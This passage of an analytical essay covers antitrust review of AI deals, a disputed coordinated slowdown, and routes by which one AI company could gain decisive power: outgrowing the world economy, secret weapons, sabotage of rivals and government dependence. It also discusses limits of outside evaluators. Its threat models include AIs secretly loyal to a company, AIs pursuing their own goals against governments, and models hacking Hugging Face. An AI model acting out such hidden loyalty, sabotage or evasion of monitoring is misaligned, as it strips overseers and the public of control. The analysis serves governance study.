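| Microsoft and Mistral AI | May 2024 | Microsoft had no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | September 2024 | The deal was a merger, but no serious threat to competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's British business was too small for a review |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had influence, but had not gained control |

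In its Inflection decision, the CMA treated a team and its know-how as a business that another company could acquire. Its OpenAI decision set a limit on minority stakes. The CMA thought that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and took 15 months to decide that this had not grown into control. The CMA could investigate again if Microsoft later acquired control.

None of the five decisions blocked a deal. The CMA assessed the companies as they were in 2024, when neither Anthropic nor Inflection sold much in Britain. Anthropic's revenue has since grown enormously, so a new deal involving it would be much less likely to escape review because the company was too small.

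In the United States, an antitrust case about search engines could have forced Google to sell its stake in Anthropic. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The Justice Department then proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would reduce the company's value and make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the department dropped the proposal, saying it could have unintended consequences, and instead asked that Google give advance notice of future AI investments.

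Judge Mehta announced his remedies in September 2025. He banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine and its Gemini app, and he ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Google didn't have to sell its browser or its stake in Anthropic. Mehta never had to decide whether a company with a monopoly in search could lawfully buy a frontier developer. But the case shows that a developer may ask the government not to act against a powerful shareholder whose money it needs.

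### Reviews that last longer than a takeoff

Even an ordinary review could take longer than a fast takeoff. The table gives the basic legal periods.

| Authority | First stage | In-depth stage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 days | Until 30 days after both companies supply the documents the authority asks for |
| European Union | 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer concessions | 90 working days, or up to 125 with extensions |
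| United Kingdom | 40 working days | 24 weeks, or up to 32 with an extension |

A full British review takes about seven months and a full European one more than five, before any extensions. Companies often spend months in preliminary talks before the formal review begins, and supplying the documents for an American review usually takes months too. Court cases add more time. Nvidia announced its purchase of the chip designer Arm in September 2020, the FTC sued in December 2021, and the companies abandoned the deal in February 2022. Microsoft announced its purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard in January 2022 and completed it 21 months later, even though a judge had refused the FTC's request to stop it.

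In a three-month takeoff, a leader that followed these rules would reach the end of the explosion before it owned its rival. The delay alone would make the purchase useless, so the authorities wouldn't have to prove anything. The waiting rule is therefore a strong barrier to buying a large developer during a fast takeoff, but it doesn't slow the leader's research.

Delay helps the buyer instead when a deal needs no notification. Nvidia closed its deal with Groq within weeks of announcing it, and investigators could only examine it afterwards. A British review can also start after a deal has closed, because companies don't have to notify the CMA in advance. But the CMA can order them to keep their businesses separate while it investigates. A leading company that wants to move quickly would therefore do well to hire staff, license technology and rent computing power, since the authorities may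 not review those deals until they are done.

A leader might also decide to break the rules. In 2025 the maximum American penalty for closing a notifiable deal too early was $53,088 a day. Three months of fines would total less than $5 million, far less than Anthropic pays for a day of compute. A court can also undo the purchase and punish people who disobey its orders. But if the leader had spent those three months training its next model on the rival's chips, it would keep that progress even after returning the chips.

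Antitrust cases brought after the fact are also slow. Facebook, now Meta, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC sued in 2020 to undo both purchases and lost in November 2025, mainly because the judge thought Meta no longer had a monopoly after the rise of competitors such as TikTok. The case against Google's search monopoly took almost five years from filing to remedies. In a slow takeoff, such cases could still matter, and a year-long review would leave plenty of time to block a merger. In a fast takeoff, the market in question would no longer exist by the time a court ruled.

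### Whether a failing rival could go to the leader

The leader might wait to buy a rival until it ran out of money. American courts recognise a failing-firm defence, which can allow an otherwise illegal merger because the company being bought would have left the market anyway. The companies must show that the rival will soon be unable to meet its financial obligations, that it couldn't reorganise successfully in bankruptcy, and that it tried in good faith to find a buyer who would do less harm to competition.

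The search for another buyer is the hardest condition of the failing-firm defence for a frontier developer to meet. Suppose OpenAI went bankrupt, the leader offered $100 billion for it, Amazon offered $20 billion, and its assets would fetch $10 billion if sold piecemeal. Under the American guidelines, any offer above the piecemeal value counts as a reasonable alternative, so Amazon's bid would defeat the defence even though creditors would much prefer the leader's. During an intelligence explosion, a developer with scarce chips, useful models and skilled researchers would probably attract several bids. The defence would be more plausible after a collapse in AI investment, when nobody else wanted to buy.

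Financial trouble can also be temporary. In April 2020 the CMA provisionally approved Amazon's purchase of a minority stake in the delivery company Deliveroo because the pandemic seemed about to ruin it. Deliveroo's business then recovered, so the CMA had to drop that reasoning and approved the deal in August on other grounds. OpenAI's large losses don't make it a failing firm as long as investors keep covering them.

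Bankruptcy would speed up the sale, because the American waiting period for many bankruptcy sales is only 15 days. The authorities could still extend that period and oppose the buyer. But the leader might not need to buy the rival. When a developer can't pay its rent, the chips go back to the cloud companies that own them, and those companies can rent them to whoever pays most. Merger control seldom covers renting computers, so the leader could rent a failed rival's chips without merger approval.

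### The dispute over a coordinated slowdown

Competition law also limits what developers can do to prevent a race. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for a slowdown of AI development and said the American government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

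Each developer has a reason to want an agreement before it slows down, because its rivals would catch up or pull further ahead if it paused alone. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's prospectus commits the company to accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but makes the rest of its proposed slowdown depend on the whole industry. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against cartels, was written to prevent competitors from agreeing to develop or sell less.

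Within days, Ferguson, speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, said that companies which asked for both regulations and an exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that he also told an audience in Washington that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable company. Google could bear rules that cost every developer the same amount more easily than a start-up could, and an exemption would let the largest companies agree on the pace of development.

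Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, made the same complaint, objecting to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere would compete against the firms that received the exemption, so Gomez has an interest in the outcome, as does Amodei. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse, though they proposed a way to hold safety talks.

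The leading developers disagreed about whether they needed a waiver. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been working together on safety for several weeks and could talk about it without one. Yet Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request than Amodei's, which was for a waiver covering conversations.

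Several current and former officials thought existing law was enough. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division before him, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, said existing laws were adequate to deal with dangerous or defective products.

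The officials' best precedent is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity from the FTC and the Justice Department. The agencies told companies that sharing technical information about threats, such as the signatures of malicious software, was unlikely to cause antitrust problems if they didn't also share prices, output or business plans. Developers could rely on similar reasoning to warn each other about a model that tries to escape its test environment. But Mondaq points out that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development, model capabilities or the timing of releases.

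Amodei's concern has more force for agreements of that kind than the officials' replies suggest. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. A court might distinguish a short joint pause after a specific discovery from a general ban on bidding, but developers' lawyers couldn't be sure that it would.

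The Justice Department can reduce this risk without a new law. Companies can describe a planned collaboration and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance. But an assurance from the department doesn't stop customers or competitors from suing, and those who win can collect three times their losses. Only Congress could reliably protect developers from such lawsuits. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether a joint slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

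A slowdown could make a takeover less likely by keeping the leader from pulling further ahead while reviews and court cases were under way. It could also protect the leading developers from newcomers if its terms let them continue but stopped others from reaching the frontier. The effect would depend on terms such as who could join, who measured each developer's progress, and when the agreement expired. A competition-law exemption that covered only a temporary pause, with no permission to merge, divide up customers or exclude smaller developers, would be much harder to use to keep out competitors.

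## From a monopoly on AI to a decisive advantage

If every barrier to a takeover failed and one company owned all the frontier developers, it would have the only first-rate AI in the world. It wouldn't yet have a decisive strategic advantage, because AI supplies only thought. To make, move and defend physical goods, the company would also need factories, energy, materials and armed force, and nearly all of these belong to others.

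The atomic bomb shows how long it can take to turn knowledge into power. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, as Wu recalls, but nobody tested a bomb until July 1945. More than 90 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went on building factories and producing nuclear material, rather than on the weapons themselves. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but they didn't give it control of the world.

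AI could shorten this process by operating machines as well as designing them. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do every job people do at a computer could also control a robot. Suitable hardware has existed since the late 1940s, when workers began handling radioactive material with remote-controlled arms, but every such machine needed either a human operator or an expensive program for each movement. A company with the only first-rate AI would therefore also have the best robot operators, though somebody would still have to build the robots.

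Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, divides this change into phases. AI first directs human workers. Later, robots build more robots without human help, and eventually machines assemble products atom by atom. As long as AI depends on human workers, the company can do little without the consent of those workers and of factory owners. It could try to escape this dependence by outproducing everyone else or by developing weapons. It could also try to make governments depend on its AI.

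### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson's Forethought essay describes how a country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, simply by growing until it produced nearly everything. If two economies both grow by 3 per cent a year, the larger one always stays the same number of times larger. But if an economy grows faster as it gets bigger, the larger one pulls away. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

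*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets the strength of the feedback. In this model, an economy that is twice as large has twice the percentage growth rate.

When growth speeds up, the same lag in years produces a larger gap in output, much as a fixed lag does in an intelligence explosion. A Forethought footnote gives the example of two countries on the same growth path, one with an economy 50 per cent larger than the other's. At 3 per cent growth, the larger is about 14 years ahead. If both later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large and produces more than 99 per cent of their combined output.

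Growth could speed up in this way because extra output could buy more AI and robots, whose labour would produce still more output. Today a country can spend extra output on machines, but it can't quickly produce more people to run them. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) assesses nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs, and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour across the economy, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

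Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading, other countries could still trade with each other and grow faster. Davidson therefore thinks an economy needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. It could then pull ahead even if trade broke down, so it could insist on terms that preserved its lead. He thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if AI multiplied American output by eight relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce almost 73 per cent of the world's output.

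A company starts from a much lower share. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, or 0.07 per cent of a world output of roughly $100 trillion. A small economy also can't easily gain half of world output by bargaining, because its trading partners know it would fall further behind if trade stopped.

A company could look for partners, but they would have reason to be wary. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Likewise, chip makers and governments that helped a company become dominant might expect it to discard them once it could manage alone. Davidson answers that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together. A government can also stop part of its own economy from breaking away, but a company has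 no such authority over its suppliers.

Some suppliers are also very hard to replace. In the discussion of the Forethought essay, Davidson thought that a leading AI company trying to bypass ASML, which makes chip-making machines, by going directly to its suppliers would still need many months, because ASML had built its factories from many years of those suppliers' output. He also doubted that hacking would help, since companies like ASML keep valuable knowledge on offline computers and in their employees' heads.

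### One trillion dollars against 400 trillion

Davidson also analyzes the case of a single company that already has a monopoly on frontier AI and therefore controls nearly all the world's thinking power, measured by quality. In his analysis, to gain a decisive advantage, the company then has to acquire more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world combined before a competitor develops equally good AI.

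Davidson estimates that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, four times annual world output of $100 trillion. Even a company spending $1 trillion a year couldn't overtake that through purchases alone. It would need factories and robots that build more factories and robots.

He generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion in that time, which is enough to overtake $400 trillion. If it doubles every year, overtaking takes almost nine years. The table gives the doubling time the company would need with different leads, assuming the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow.

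| Time before a rival catches up | Doubling time needed from $1 trillion | Doubling time needed from $250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 11 days | 9 days |
| Six months | 21 days | 17 days |
| Nine months | 32 days | 26 days |
| Two years | 85 days | 69 days |

Time matters much more than starting capital. A company that starts with a quarter of the money needs only two more doublings, but one with three months instead of nine must grow three times as fast. A company with a very high share price might raise the money easily, but it would struggle to find $1 trillion of suitable machines for sale within a few months.

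The $400 trillion target may be too high. One reader pointed out that a company with abundant skilled labour wouldn't need half of the world's capital to outgrow everyone else, and that much of that capital is poorly suited to making more machines. If only a tenth of it mattered, the company would have to overtake $40 trillion. With a nine-month lead, it could then take about seven weeks for each doubling, which is still very fast for heavy industry.

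### How quickly factories could make more factories

When he wrote the essay, Davidson thought physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI arrived, so he thought the company probably wouldn't gain a decisive advantage. Binder reached a similar figure using US government tables of what about 400 industries bought from one another in 2017, along with companion tables of the equipment each industry uses. He assumed that robots and computers replaced human labour, then calculated how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested all its output.

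A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, doing work that would cost $30 an hour in wages, would pay for itself in six weeks. But the whole economy can't double that fast, because the robot also needs a factory to work in, and that factory needs steel, machine tools and electricity.

Binder's more technical post, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds the main costs and delays one at a time. These are the resulting doubling times, converted from annual growth rates.

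| Cumulative assumptions | Plants run day and night, with normal stoppages | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

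Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two columns. If the company consumed nothing and started with $1 trillion of well-chosen capital, it would need six to ten years to overtake $400 trillion, which is much longer than any lead in AI has lasted.

It would probably also lose time at the beginning, because today's economy makes too few of the machines that a self-copying industry needs. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of American output, but would make up 17 per cent in an economy growing at the maximum rate. Binder estimates that the changeover would take several years. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Meanwhile, investors competing for machine tools and construction would drive up their prices.

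Binder considers these figures conservative because they leave out any new technology beyond what is needed to automate human work. Davidson later revised his essay because a company that had just been through a software intelligence explosion would have far better engineers than any in history. He now thinks the calculation should start at the end of the software explosion instead of at the arrival of AGI, which makes monthly doublings more plausible.

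He gave another reason why the company could do better than his first calculation implied. It would build its capital in many successive generations and could improve the design each time. The rest of the world could build as many machines in one go, but would learn less from them. A reader added that capital needn't double every month from the start. If growth sped up so that the doubling time halved after every three doublings, a first doubling time of about 2.4 months would be enough.

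Davidson also decided that some of his assumptions had been too favourable to the company. In the discussion, he suggested a more plausible case in which the company had a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital and robots that doubled every month at first, then faster. If the robots kept doubling monthly, the company would end up with only $16 trillion, or 4 per cent of what it needed to overtake. To succeed, it would need them to double every 17 days on average, and he still expected it to fail.

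How far doublings can speed up depends on how long a machine takes to copy itself. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the generation time, and argues that faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once the generation time couldn't get any shorter. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which Binder treats as close to best current practice. If capital doubled every 168 days, the company would need about four years. Factories might double faster if each one made equipment for several others, and very small machines might copy themselves much faster. Davidson thinks physical infrastructure could double within weeks at the limits of technology, but nobody has built anything like the machines this would require.

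The weakest part of the economic route is the assumption that the company could shorten doubling times from about a year to a few weeks before its lead ran out. The best defence of this assumption is that we have no experience of industry designed by superhuman engineers. A forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but showed very little about how likely it was. Davidson called it "plausible" but "unlikely" that one company would outgrow the world.

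A company could gain a decisive advantage much more easily if its monopoly lasted for many years. It might prolong the monopoly by continually buying up chips or sabotaging other projects, and then it could succeed even if its capital doubled only once a year. But it would have to remain the only frontier developer for most of a decade while others could see its factories spreading.

Davidson suggests that space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever took control of most of the rest could stay ahead even after everyone else had equally good technology. SpaceX already has the rockets to start expanding into space. But if other space powers claimed resources in proportion to their economies, this expansion would preserve the existing balance of economic power. Expanding into space also comes too late to help a company that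 hasn't yet built a large industry on Earth.

### Developing weapons in secret

A company with a much smaller share of the world's factories might still gain power over states. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra considers a company that keeps its best AI to itself instead of selling it. She finds it plausible that the company could use its vast workforce of superintelligent AIs to quickly develop weapons that would seriously threaten the US military.

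*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how history would have gone if technology had advanced ten times as fast. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. At that speed, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of ordinary progress. A lead of that size can help an army but rarely lets it defeat everyone. To get 30 years ahead within nine months, the company would need progress 40 times as fast as usual.

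In their podcast conversation, Davidson and MacAskill discuss how a country with twice its rival's output could be about 30 years ahead in technology, enough for military dominance. In the past, countries took roughly 30 years to double their output, and their technology improved over that time. But in the kind of growth Binder describes, an economy expands by copying existing factories, so a country that doubled its output would have twice as many weapons but not better ones.

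A numerical advantage can still be large. Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a country two years ahead of its rival would produce four times as much, and that automated factories could make drones and shells without workers. A company just starting to build such factories wouldn't have that advantage over the United States, which spends nearly a trillion dollars a year on its armed forces.

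Better weapons also need physical tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow down research, but they think AI could make each experiment far more useful. It could reuse old data, replace some tests with simulations and do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to design the rest. Nuclear weapons research provides some support for this. The United States has maintained its nuclear weapons without a test explosion since 1992, partly by using simulations. But it could check those simulations against data from more than 1,000 earlier tests, which a company designing an entirely new weapon would not have.

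How much the company would have to build, and how soon anyone would notice, depends on the weapon.

| Weapon | What the company would need | What it would have to test | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberweapons | Its own chips and software | Attacks on copies of military systems that it can only partly see | Perhaps nobody before their use |
| A large drone force | Factories for aircraft, batteries and explosives | Flights and live ammunition | Suppliers, neighbours and foreign satellites |
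| A shield against nuclear missiles | Sensors, interceptors and launch sites | Interceptions of realistic missiles | Any country that tracks launches |
| A way to disable missile submarines | Large underwater sensor networks or fleets | Trials against submarines at sea | Navies and equipment suppliers |

The weapons a company could most easily hide are the least useful for holding territory. Cyberattacks could shut down power stations or paralyse an army's communications, but soldiers could still drive to the company's data centres and cut the cables. The company would need robots or human fighters to stop them. A biological weapon might also need little space, but it would endanger the company's own staff and customers, and the company couldn't use it to run a country.

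Hidden cyberweapons might be more useful against other developers than against armies. AI models have already hacked Hugging Face, and the leading company's models could be much better at hacking. In the discussion of Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo argued that a company only six months ahead would look for ways to slow its rivals, because otherwise it would soon have to share power with them. He thought this applied to American companies too, since companies often break the law when they expect to get away with it. Davidson considered sabotage Kokotajlo's strongest argument. If sabotage held competitors back for years, the company would have time to build the factories that the other weapons require.

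Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to world domination. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both can threaten to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Before the nuclear age, a country with a much larger economy could usually build a much stronger army and force its will on others. The ability to retaliate after an attack, called a second-strike capability, largely protects a country from this.

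Davidson agreed that he had overlooked nuclear deterrence, but replied that a country with such a large economic advantage would also gain an enormous technological one, which at some point would probably let it remove other countries' ability to strike back. He admitted this was more speculative. An attacker would have to find almost every submarine and mobile launcher at about the same time, because even one surviving submarine can destroy many cities. The attacker could test parts of its plan, but not the whole operation.

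Nuclear deterrence protects Russia from an American company better than it protects the United States, because an American president can hardly threaten a nuclear strike on California. But the American government could take a company's assets by force, as Christiano warned. The military route is therefore hardest before the weapons work, when the company has already given the government strong reason to intervene but can't yet resist.

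Secrecy and speed would both help the company. If a test that looked like ordinary research led to a finished weapon within weeks, officials might not understand the danger in time. The company could also work with part of the government. If its factories made drones for the Pentagon, it would look like a normal military contractor, and nobody would send soldiers to close them. Davidson describes a related danger, in which a small group seizes control of a country and has obedient AIs run its government and economy. The advantage would then go to that group, which might not be the company that built the AIs.

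### When governments can't manage without one company

A company might gain this kind of power without making any weapons. Cotra argues that governments will need AI to protect people from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already rely on AI to find and repair flaws before attackers using AI can exploit them. Auditors might need it to detect new kinds of fraud, and the police might need it to stop murders committed with drones. Eventually, armies would depend on AI to defend themselves against other countries' AI.

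As long as several developers have similar models, a government can choose between them. But Cotra thinks that if an intelligence explosion put one company far ahead, other companies' AI might become useless for defending against the leader's. She writes that we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". The police and the army would then depend on a single AI supplier. Cotra writes that if that supplier had trained its AI to obey the chief executive rather than the normal chain of command, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole government.

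Dependence on one company has already affected a war. In September 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to turn on SpaceX's Starlink internet service near Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet with naval drones. Ukraine's army relied on Starlink and had no comparable alternative. Musk could prevent the operation, though he couldn't order Ukraine to carry out another. The following year, the Pentagon signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, which made Ukraine's access less dependent on Musk's goodwill.

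An AI company could have more influence than Starlink because its product makes decisions. If the company openly threatened to switch off a government's AI, it could demand money or favourable laws, but the threat would also give the government a strong reason to take over its data centres. An AI that was secretly loyal to the company would be more dangerous. If it planned police operations, it could target the company's opponents more than its supporters while officials believed that it was following their orders.

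A government could limit the threat of a shutdown by running the model on its own computers, but the copy would keep any hidden loyalty and would still need updates. Without updates, it could quickly become inadequate. If AI efficiency doubled every month, the government's model would be only a sixteenth as efficient as the leader's after four months.

The most doubtful part of Cotra's argument is how quickly governments would hand over essential work. Armies and police forces often take years to adopt new equipment, so a three-month takeoff might end before most of them had changed anything. Governments would then have to become dependent before the explosion, while several developers were still competing and officials had a choice. In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which spread its early reliance over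 four suppliers.

Governments can become more dependent on an AI company without installing new systems. Once an agency has connected a company's model to its files and equipment, replacing it with a much better version can be as easy as updating software. The agency might give the new model more responsibility within days if an attack left no time for a normal review. If the leader also bought the other suppliers, a government with four separate contracts could end up dependent on one company without having chosen to.

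The company also depends on the government, because it needs electricity, enforceable contracts and permission to export its products. Binder mentions that the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 a few days after Anthropic released it, because of the model's hacking abilities. Officials can therefore act quickly against a developer while they still have other ways to protect the country. They would have much less freedom to do so if the model they wanted to restrict were also their main defence against attacks.

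Dependence gives the company power only if the company also controls its own AI. Cotra thinks similar training methods could lead AI systems to undermine human control. If the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries both had goals of their own, they might cooperate against both governments. An AI like that could also turn against the company that built it, so the chief executive might wrongly believe he had an obedient army.

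Kokotajlo suggested a political version of this route, in which a leading company uses a crisis to persuade the government to put all American developers' chips into one project to beat China. This would require neither hidden loyalty nor a completed takeover. The leader might not legally acquire its rivals' property, but the terms could require most of the chips to run the most advanced company's AI, or put that company's executives in charge. The leader could then use its rivals' compute without any of them agreeing to sell. Kokotajlo found this "all too plausible" because politics can change very fast in an emergency.

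## What governments could do, and the case for and against several developers

A government can stop a company from gaining this kind of power only if it finds out in time. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned that there might be no "externally visible warning shots" before the company was far ahead. Outsiders have so far followed AI progress by watching companies build data centres and release models. But a software intelligence explosion needs few new chips, and a company could keep its best model for its own research instead of releasing it.

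Stix and her co-authors gave an example of how much AI systems doing research could speed up a company's progress. If the company's algorithms normally become 3 times as efficient in a year, and the AI systems raise that to 9 times, the company makes a normal year's progress every six months, because two threefold gains make a ninefold gain. About a year and a half later, METR found a speed-up of roughly that size inside Anthropic.

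### What outsiders learned about Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though METR didn't think AI could yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

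These findings are newer than the staff surveys from the first half of the year, and they make an intelligence explosion look closer. If capability now doubles every two months instead of every four, a developer with a three-month lead is 2.8 times as capable as its rival instead of 1.7 times.

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the graph includes Anthropic's unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Stix and her co-authors were therefore right about how little outsiders can see, and METR learned of the acceleration because Anthropic gave it access.

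Even a company that cooperates may report a speed-up late. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one, a threshold it set for itself (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). In August it reported publicly that it hadn't reached this threshold. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic called it plausible that the true speed-up was more than twofold, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

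Reviews also take time. If a company's AI capability doubled every month, it would grow almost sixfold during an 11-week investigation, so the findings would be out of date by the time the investigation ended.

The public cannot check METR's work either. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a good reason to withhold the details from rivals, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a government that can protect secrets. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress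 subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

### Disclosure laws and embedded evaluators

California law gives officials some information without a subpoena. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to report serious safety incidents and send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries rely on the companies' own assessments and normally come every three months, so a three-month takeoff could begin just after one summary and end before the next.

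The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations could pose a systemic risk. Frontier developers already train models above that level, so the rule identifies these developers but can't show when one of them speeds up. Many laws apply when a company "deploys" a model. Stix and her co-authors examined over 20 legal texts and found that most could be read to cover internal use, but a regulator might first have to persuade a court to accept that reading.

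An evaluator who works inside the company could notice a change much sooner. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give such evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month six companies signed a White House accord that included independent outside auditors. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and signalled that the government would not regulate for now.

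OpenAI announced its first four assessors in November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms. Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that its models secretly work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns by trial and error), and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

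These terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired said they feared the company was retreating from its promise.

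Anthropic chose Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have significant commercial ties to the companies they assess. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by firms it hasn't worked with before.

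More access wouldn't guarantee a reliable investigation. The two METR researchers and a colleague who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the investigators as saying that the agents' findings were often wrong or overconfident. An intelligence explosion would produce far more material, and the AI best able to analyse it might be the one under investigation.

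Outsiders now have a fair chance of noticing a gradual acceleration at a company that wants them to see it. They could easily miss a fast one, or even a gradual one at a company that limits what its evaluators can see.

### What a government could do once it knew

The United States matters most here because most leading developers are American. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities for national defence and require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers'. A president might use it to reserve the leader's data centres for defence work, or to make cloud companies keep serving the leader's rivals. It is less clear whether the Act could force a company to hand over or retrain a model. Congress must also periodically renew most of the Act's powers.

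In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It also threatened to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and then did so. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked much of the government's action. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the next quarter. A developer with plenty of other customers can therefore survive losing government business, and a leader in an intelligence explosion would need that business even less.

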